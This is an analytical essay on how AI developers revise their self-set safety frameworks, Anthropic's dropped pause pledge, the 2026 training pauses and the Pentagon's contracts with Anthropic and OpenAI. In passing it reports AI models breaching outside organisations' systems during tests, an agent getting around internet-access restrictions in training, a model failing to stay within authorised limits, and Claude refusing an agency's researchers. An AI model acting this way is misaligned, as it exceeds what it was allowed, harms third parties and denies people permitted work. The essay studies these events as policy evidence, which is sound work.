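In most frameworks, the developer describes a *capability threshold*, an ability that would make a model dangerous. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make biological weapons. The developer promises to test whether its models have reached the threshold and lists the safeguards it would then need, such as filters on dangerous requests or better security against theft of the model. It may also promise to delay or pause its work if the safeguards are not ready.

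*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. For important actions such as pausing development, most developers used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company can do almost anything without breaking a promise worded like that, so it has little need to amend it.

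Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on involving internal auditors. Anthropic was more specific than most, and its first policy required the board of directors to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. A board can stop executives from loosening a rule, but it is still part of the company the rule restricts.

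### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions of developers' safety frameworks and identified 710 commitments. Zhu counted any statement that the developer would do something, intended to or might as a commitment, then recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it in the next version, and which commitments were new.

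A change counted as material if it affected what the commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how firmly the developer was committed, what the developer would disclose, or what would happen as a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not.

Zhu then checked whether a reader could learn from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, that this commitment had changed in this direction. Zhu classed the change as announced if so, partly announced if the developer mentioned only the general subject, and silent if the developer didn't mention the subject at all. Microsoft's change was partly announced, for example, when it wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" after moving from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve. Zhu's strict test counts partly announced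 changes as silent, and the lenient test does not.

Across all twelve pairs of framework versions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. The figures on changes the developers did not mention come from eight pairs, because xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

| Kind of change | Silent on the strict test | Silent on the lenient test |
|---|---|---|
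| All material changes | 64% | 30% |
| Weakened, removed or moved | 70% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 52% | 30% |
| Added | 62% | 27% |

In the second version of its framework, from April 2025, OpenAI dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. It replaced the promise with a clause that left outside evaluation to its own discretion, and did not list the change among the twelve items in the changelog.

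Developers sometimes say openly that they have loosened a rule. Meta used to promise not to release a model if tests put it in the company's high-risk category. In 2026 it said it would release such a model if safeguards reduced the risk enough, and it noted the change in its changelog. But in 2025 Meta had replaced the previous version of its framework with an edited file that had the same version number. The edit narrowed the whole framework by deleting a reference to models that match, rather than exceed, the most capable ones.

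Stelling and colleagues had already found weakened commitments at xAI and Google DeepMind. In August 2025 xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had a threshold for a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. In September 2025 it removed the example and the dates, and limited the threshold to models already used this way. This made the definition vaguer, although Google DeepMind's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions, which a reader would probably take to mean that it had made them more precise.

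### How much the percentages prove

The 75% figure leaves out the 173 commitments that developers added. A new commitment usually restricts the developer, so it makes sense to count additions as tightenings when asking whether a framework became looser overall. Counting all 173 this way lowers the share of weakenings to about 48% of material changes.

| Developer | Revisions traced | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Share weakened, counting additions as tightenings |
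|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 39% |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 14% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 43% |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 46% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 71% |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 | 49% |

By this count, only Anthropic and OpenAI weakened their frameworks more often than they tightened them. But the overall figure depends heavily on Meta, which added 57 commitments in one revision. Without Meta, weakenings are 55% of the total.

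Neither figure accounts for the size of a change. Anthropic's 2026 revision removed a promise to delete a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in certain circumstances when the company's security was not good enough. That counts as one change, as does Microsoft's move to less frequent discussions. An added statement that a developer "may" do something would also count as one. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in some ways and weaker in others. This makes the total look worse, but leaving out all 54 such commitments lowers the 75% only to 70%.

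The evidence on whether developers announced their changes is less solid. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first round of coding, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 codes individually and spot-checked the rest. Zhu used more Claude models for the later reliability checks, so Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, and every independent coder was a model made by a company in the study. The models agreed closely on whether a commitment had become weaker, but much less on whether the developer had announced the change. On the question of announcement, two of them scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

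Zhu also re-examined every code that conflicted with an earlier set of model runs. This reduced the share of silent changes from 53% to 30% on the lenient test, but only from 67% to 64% on the strict test. Most of the changes that switched went from silent to partly announced, and both count as silent on the strict test. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that readers cannot identify most changes from a developer's own account, but the number of changes the developer never mentioned is much less certain.

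On the strict test, 70% of weakenings are silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient test the figures are 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be chance. Developers mention the subject of a rule change about as often whether they weaken or strengthen the rule, but they are less likely to say which way it moved when they weaken it. This need not be deliberate, because the people who write a changelog may just be proud of what they have added.

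Even with these problems, the study is better evidence of loosening than a list of notorious examples, because Zhu also traced each framework's ordinary commitments. But it can't show that frameworks loosen *because* developers control them, since it doesn't compare them with similar rules that someone else controls.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic has the longest record of revisions. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a safety framework, which it calls its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build more powerful models before it could follow the safety procedures for them.

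A footnote in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic widened this exception in the policy's second version, in October 2024. The company could then lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of the policy's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

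The same version weakened the pledge itself. If Anthropic could not put the next level of safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and the chief executive and another senior officer could approve temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. A narrower promise to pause the training of some models remained, but the general pledge of 2023 was already much weaker when Anthropic publicly dropped it in 2026.

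In the second version, Anthropic also admitted that it had not fully kept to the first. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late because its staff wanted to improve them. Anthropic (2026) still publishes this admission with its history of the policy, and it judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay was trivial, but Anthropic responded by doubling the interval between tests from three months to six so that nobody would have to rush.

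| Date | Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind | Tightening |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Weakens the promise and allows more time between tests | Mostly loosening |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Mostly tightening |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from a security standard | Loosening |
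| February 2026 | 3.0 | Drops the pause pledge and adds public reports on risk | Mostly loosening |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Clarifies a threshold and notes that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Slight loosening |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews | Tightening |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | Revises a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Revises the threshold for automated AI research | Unclear |

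Version 3.0 was the largest revision. Anthropic now separates what it promises to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to maintain its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but stronger security, meant to stop governments from stealing its models, is now only a recommendation. It will still delay development if it cannot make a strong case that the risk is under control, but only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

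According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy started with strict safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors did not have similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt stricter ones if competitors do or if it is clearly ahead.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to report every three to six months on the risks from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It also publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of goals that it describes as public but not binding. One goal was to build a system that finds weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters better than outside testers can. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, though Anthropic itself set the goal and judged the result.

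The revision also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models might soon have reached. The old policy required extra safety work once a model could do everything an entry-level Anthropic researcher could do remotely. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches the new threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of progress. A model could do an entry-level researcher's job and still fall far short of this new threshold.

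### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave several reasons for dropping the pledge. Anthropic's leaders thought its models could well reach the next thresholds within two years. The old policy implied that the company would then have to protect them against attackers with a government's resources. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time except by pausing, possibly for years, and he expected some competitors to treat a pause as an opportunity. He also thought a pause would persuade few governments to act, because the company would probably be unable to prove its models either safe or dangerous.

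Karnofsky also argued that the pledge distorted the company's judgment. If Anthropic decided that a model had reached a threshold, it might have to stop work, so its staff were under great pressure to decide that the model had not. He did not think the staff had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself.

An AI developer can also escape a self-set limit by deciding that its model has not reached the threshold. The developer in the earlier example would lose 8 by pausing or 3 by breaking its promise, but it would lose almost nothing by deciding this if outsiders could not check. A larger penalty for breaking the promise would then make things worse, because it would give the developer a stronger reason to misjudge its model.

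Karnofsky credited the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That took cooperation from many parts of the company that had other priorities, and the policy made it clear to everyone that the leadership wanted it done. This supports the view that internal rules can restrict an organisation, at least when the goal is achievable and the organisation's leaders still want to achieve it.

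Williams and Freund initially disliked the revision but came to see it more favourably. If Anthropic had kept the pledge, they reasoned, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used its exception and argued that going ahead added little danger, even if that wasn't true. They thought it better to drop the pledge openly than to keep one that nobody would follow. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own pledges without being as transparent.

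One reason they were not more concerned is that they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. That is a reasonable defence of the revision, but accepting it means accepting most of the case against limits that companies set for themselves. If people who follow the company closely expected it to break its promise when it became hard to keep, the promise was never very binding.

Some critics felt misled. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had said the policy bound the company to the mast, the Ulysses comparison that Elster also uses. Others said people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, but said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it had always intended the policy to be "a living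 document".

Both sides can be right about the past, since the policy always allowed for revision and staff may sincerely have described it as binding. Elster's conditions suggest why that description was wrong. Unlike Ulysses, who could not untie himself, Anthropic could revise the pledge by following its own procedure.

### Was it a correction?

Loosening a rule is more likely to be a correction if new evidence about the danger came first, the organisation published its reasons, the same process also tightens rules, and outsiders could object before the change took effect. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework does badly on the first condition. Anthropic's main reason was competition, as it argued that a developer that paused alone would let less careful developers set the pace. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the company was preparing for a future problem.

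The new evidence about danger did not clearly favour loosening the framework. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The evidence on automated research suggested more danger, since Anthropic was finding it harder to show that its models were below the old threshold.

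Anthropic's published account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words, by Zhu's count, and explained at length why the company had dropped the pledge. But a reader could not identify 58 of the 86 material changes from that account, and it did not mention even the general subject of 27 of them. One of these changes concerned a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published *redlines*, marked-up copies showing every edit, for five of its revisions, but not for this one.

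The same process has also tightened some rules. For example, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews. Version 3.0 added 26 commitments, but it strengthened only four existing ones and weakened, removed or moved 56.

Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its safety framework on the day it took effect, and outsiders had no formal chance to object beforehand. After readers pointed out that some wording was unclear, Anthropic clarified it in April. By contrast, the National Institutes of Health had to publish proposed changes to its DNA guidelines in advance.

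So Anthropic meets the condition about reasons for its best-known change but not for many others, partly meets the condition about tightening, and largely fails the remaining two. This doesn't prove the revision was wrong. Dropping the pledge might be sensible if a pause by one company would achieve nothing, even though the danger had not fallen. But the change would then be a concession to competition, and calling it a correction would hide the fact that the risk the pledge was meant to address remains.

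### When a competitor's behaviour loosens the rule

OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a system with high-risk capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said at the time that it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose.

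There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. Suppose one developer's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests, and a competitor releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50%. Criminals will probably use the competitor's model, so the first developer's stricter safeguards annoy its legitimate customers without preventing much harm. Blocking 70% instead might add little danger.

But a third developer can then make the same argument, pointing to two competitors with weak safeguards. Each company may be right that its own decision makes little difference, yet all of them end up less careful than when they started. If the competitor later improves its safeguards to 95%, the first developer's model becomes the easiest one to misuse. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could collectively weaken standards in this way.

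Each developer also decides for itself whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable. In the terms used for the FBI's rules, the restricted party is granting itself a waiver. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge an adjustment makes it harder to grant a waiver secretly, but outsiders still could not block it.

A clause about competitors can also lead a developer to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and it can match them at a similar cost. If several developers made that promise, one company's improvement could spread to the others. But the most effective safeguards may also be the most expensive, in which case the promise might not cover them.

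### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted new restrictions in the second half of 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI models that can carry out computer tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that badly configured tests had led its models to breach three organisations since April.

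According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted outside evaluators' tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work again in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. It stopped other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident of its additional safeguards. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its next major model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits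 of what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI also decided to revise its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The newest version Zhu found in September was still the April 2025 one, which contains the clause about competitors. Until OpenAI publishes a new text, outsiders cannot tell whether the rewrite tightens the old promises or drops some of them, as Anthropic's did.

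Anthropic went further at the end of November. Amodei (2026), who runs the company, explained its steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one from November to January. It is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computers that better protect its models from theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors.

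Amodei said the delay was not a response to a particular safety problem, and he called the company's delays costly. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only eleven days earlier, so the delay could disappoint its new investors.

### Restraint without a rule

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it then held back some of its work twice in the same year. These pauses suggest that a company without a binding rule will not always put its products first. Anthropic's policy left it free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, and the company made this clearer in April. A count of changes to frameworks, such as Zhu's, would miss this restraint because it happened without any change to the text.

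OpenAI's pauses are a weaker test of the same point because the company still had a framework in force. In September it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the framework's highest risk level for cyberattacks. The framework may have contributed to OpenAI's caution, along with embarrassment over the attack on Hugging Face.

Both companies' incidents were recent and very public. Pausing in those months hurt them less than it normally would, because customers and politicians were already worried and a second incident would have done much more damage. Anthropic's November decision is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because Amodei did not attribute it to an incident. But it came only four months after the company disclosed its own incident, while people were still discussing the attack on Hugging Face.

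The pauses were also short, or are too recent to judge, and each company can end its own at any time. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. If so, outsiders can learn little from its good decisions about when it will make the next one.

Voluntary pauses can also make a binding rule look less useful than it is. Suppose a company would choose to stop in eight out of ten dangerous situations. A rule would change nothing in those eight, and people who saw only them would conclude that the company didn't need it. The rule would matter in the other two, when the company did not want to stop. The time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described produces cases like those two.

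Amodei wrote in his essay that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The events of 2026 show that they are sometimes willing. Holding a model back would be harder if there had been no recent incident and a competitor was about to overtake them. Anthropic's current policy does not commit it to pause in that situation, because it promises to delay only while it has a significant lead.

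## What happens when AI contracts rely on changeable rules

A contract should be harder to loosen than a safety framework, because one party normally cannot amend it without the other's agreement. But a contract can refer to rules that one party writes. In early 2026 the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic from military work because the company insisted on its own limits. The Pentagon then signed an agreement with OpenAI that relies partly on Pentagon policies.

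### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy was looser for the military than for ordinary customers. The military could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits through the software or see how the military used the model, so it had to rely on the Pentagon to follow the policy.

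In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, so other developers would face the same demand.

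Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If so, a promise to obey the law protects people less than it used to, because the technology has changed and the law has not kept up. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, an objection that might not apply to better models.

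Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called his concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a *supply chain risk*, which would keep it out of defence contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

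Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

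### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk, by the statute's definition | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | A federal trial court in California | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
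| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Position on 4 December 2026 | Designation blocked | Designation in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but held that it could not impose such broad penalties on Anthropic.

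The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with the military's needs during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The final ruling in September also deferred to the Pentagon. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation, according to a law firm's summary, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority did not think it mattered whether Anthropic meant any harm, but Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the statute as requiring malicious intent.

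The majority cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions. This seems to be an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin had also considered. She noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem.

The courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. That conclusion helped the government answer the charge of retaliation, but it makes the ruling more important for other vendors, because a company that never criticises the government could still be excluded for insisting on a limit.

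On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by 4 December whether to rehear the case.

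The Pentagon has not softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". It also reports, citing CNBC, that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

The designation reverses the incentive in the earlier example, where a developer kept its promise because breaking it carried an outside penalty of 6. If the government instead imposes that penalty for keeping the promise, the developer loses 14 by keeping it and only 3 by breaking it. Anthropic told the California court that the government's actual measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

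### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. It published excerpts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI opposed the designation and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI developer the same terms.

OpenAI named three uses it would not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two closely match Anthropic's limits. But OpenAI agreed that the Pentagon may use its models for "all lawful purposes", wording that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI argued that existing law, other contract terms and its technical safeguards would together rule out the three uses.

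Under the published terms on weapons, the Pentagon may not use the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It must also rigorously test AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems under Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023.

On 2 March the parties added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data the government has bought. OpenAI also reported the Pentagon's assurance that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the system without a new agreement. That assurance does not appear in the contract language OpenAI published.

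The amendment was a real concession by the Pentagon, because agencies can lawfully buy much of this data. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a risk for insisting on limits beyond the law, and days later it accepted such a limit from OpenAI. But the new terms cover only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. An agency that incidentally picks up Americans' messages while collecting foreigners' messages could argue that it did not intend to monitor the Americans.

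### Frozen and moving references

Suppose a homeowner hires an electrician in 2026, and their contract requires the wiring to meet "the 2023 electrical code". This is a *frozen reference*, so the electrician still has to meet the 2023 version even if the authorities relax the code before the work is finished. If the contract instead says "the applicable electrical code", which is a *moving reference*, the electrician can probably follow the relaxed version.

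The Pentagon's contract with OpenAI raises the same question, except that the Pentagon also writes some of the rules the contract refers to. If the contract follows later changes to those rules, the Pentagon can loosen it by loosening its own policy. If the contract refers to a fixed version, the Pentagon needs OpenAI's agreement to loosen it.

A frozen reference matters only when the rule becomes looser. If Congress passed a stricter surveillance law in 2027, the Pentagon would have to obey it regardless of the contract. Under OpenAI's reading, the contract would therefore set a minimum standard that later laws could add to.

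OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to follow current standards even if the government changed them. An anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten argues that most of the published text does not support this. The permission for "all lawful purposes" has no date, though OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said the company intended it to refer to the law when the contract was signed. The post's writers and a national security lawyer they consulted considered that a very unusual reading. OpenAI's account of its intent would carry more weight if the contract stated that intent.

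### A weaker weapons directive

Suppose that in 2027 the Pentagon replaces the 2023 directive with a weaker one. The new version allows computer simulations in place of realistic tests and requires no human judgment after a commander switches on a weapon. The Pentagon then wants an OpenAI model to choose targets for a group of drones it has tested only in simulations, and no statute forbids this.

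| Contract term | If the reference moves | If the reference is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| "All lawful purposes" | Allows the drones | Allows them only if they meet the old standards |
| No independent direction of weapons where policy "requires human control" | No longer prevents this use, because the new policy does not require human control | Prevents it only if the 2023 directive counts as requiring human control |
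| Testing under the directive dated 25 January 2023 | Accepts simulations | Requires realistic tests |

Some of the contract's terms could stay fixed while others change with the rules they cite. The testing term includes a date, which would serve little purpose if the term followed later versions. The other two terms have no date, so on the most natural reading they would follow later versions. On that reading, if the requirement for human judgment were dropped, the Pentagon would still have to test the drones realistically, but once they passed, it could let the model choose the targets.

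The Pentagon could also try to avoid the testing requirement by arguing that the general permission for "all lawful purposes" takes precedence. Astral Codex Ten's understanding is that later clauses do not automatically override that permission. But courts often give a specific term priority over a general one. A court could also enforce both terms by allowing any lawful use that has passed the tests. OpenAI seems to have the better argument on this point.

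Even if OpenAI is right that the whole contract is frozen, the contract would be less protective than the company's promise not to support autonomous weapons. It would lock in the 2023 directive, which does not require a person to approve each attack, so the Pentagon could argue that the directive does not require "human control."

Contracts that rely on changeable rules are also hard to monitor when the government does not publish those rules. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing military targets without announcing the change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the revised text as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The document is not classified, but the latest edition available to the public dates from 2018.

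A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions, and the new passage describes future systems, not current ones. But OpenAI's contract also requires uses to be consistent with "operational requirements" and established oversight protocols. If those phrases include such doctrine, outsiders could read the whole contract and still not know what it permits.

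### OpenAI's other safeguards

OpenAI relies on how it delivers its models as well as on the contract's wording. It argues that the Pentagon could not use the models to power fully autonomous weapons because the company provides them only through the cloud, on remote computers, and such weapons would need the model to run on the weapon itself.

The critics answer that a model in the cloud could steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot can, and they are right. Running the model in the cloud does rule out weapons that have to work without a connection, which matters when the enemy jams signals. But it would not stop the Pentagon from using the model in the drone example, as long as the drones stayed connected.

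Cloud access also lets OpenAI run its own technical safeguards, including filters called *classifiers*. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over these safeguards and can use them to verify that nobody is crossing its limits. It criticises other developers for removing safeguards from their military models and relying on usage policies. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, which partly supports this criticism.

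The critics say OpenAI has published too little about the safeguards for anyone to assess them. They also ask whether the classifiers would block a lawful use that OpenAI opposes. If so, the safeguards could be the most important limit in the agreement, and the critics find it strange that OpenAI has not published the term that lets it block such uses.

This power would also be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. In March Michael told the California court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation, although Anthropic could not do either once the military had deployed the model. OpenAI says it can update its classifiers while the military is using its models, which would give it more control than Anthropic had. Either the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the kind of control it said it feared from Anthropic, or OpenAI has less freedom to block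 requests than it suggests.

OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will also help oversee the work. The lawyer the critics consulted doubted that the Pentagon would meaningfully involve these employees in sensitive operations. They might still notice a pattern of misuse and warn OpenAI, but neither side has explained what they would see or whether they could stop anything.

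If the Pentagon breaks the agreement, OpenAI can terminate it. But OpenAI would then lose a customer, and the company has seen how the Pentagon treated Anthropic.

Because the full contract is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell which clause prevails when two conflict or who decides whether a use is lawful. They also cannot check whether the Pentagon can demand weaker safeguards, or how the contract defines an autonomous weapon. The outcome of the drone example could depend on that definition, and Tan argues that people disagree about what the term means. The parties may also have amended the contract again since March.

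### Vendors change their policies too

Some vendors have loosened their own limits on military use without any pressure from a contract. In January 2024, OpenAI removed the ban on military uses of its models from its usage policy but kept a rule against using its services to develop weapons. In 2018, after employees protested its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that pledge in February 2025.

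The companies could change these rules themselves, and they loosened them as governments became more interested in buying AI. If a customer had signed a contract in 2023 that required it to follow OpenAI's usage policy, a moving reference would have removed the ban on military use from the contract the following January, while a frozen reference would have kept it.

Anthropic's refusal is evidence on the other side. In the month that it dropped its pledge to pause, it kept two limits on military use despite a threat to much of its business. But it had already agreed to give up most of its other limits. According to Michael, Anthropic had also suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic would have decided whether to grant this waiver.

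OpenAI's technical safeguards can be changed in the same way. If the company has full discretion over its classifiers, it can relax them for the Pentagon without amending the contract. They can also privately agree to amend the contract. An American whose data the military analysed would not be a party to the contract and would probably have no right to enforce it. The contract therefore protects the public only as long as OpenAI wants to enforce it.

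### Who should decide

The Pentagon argues that an elected government should decide how the military uses its tools. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the dispute was less about those two uses than about who had the authority to forbid them.

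There is also the practical argument that a commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work, and that planning around several vendors with different rules would be difficult. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) criticised Judge Lin for giving too little weight to this uncertainty. Michael's comments in November suggest that the restrictions could also affect ordinary defence work. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, work that many Pentagon suppliers do.

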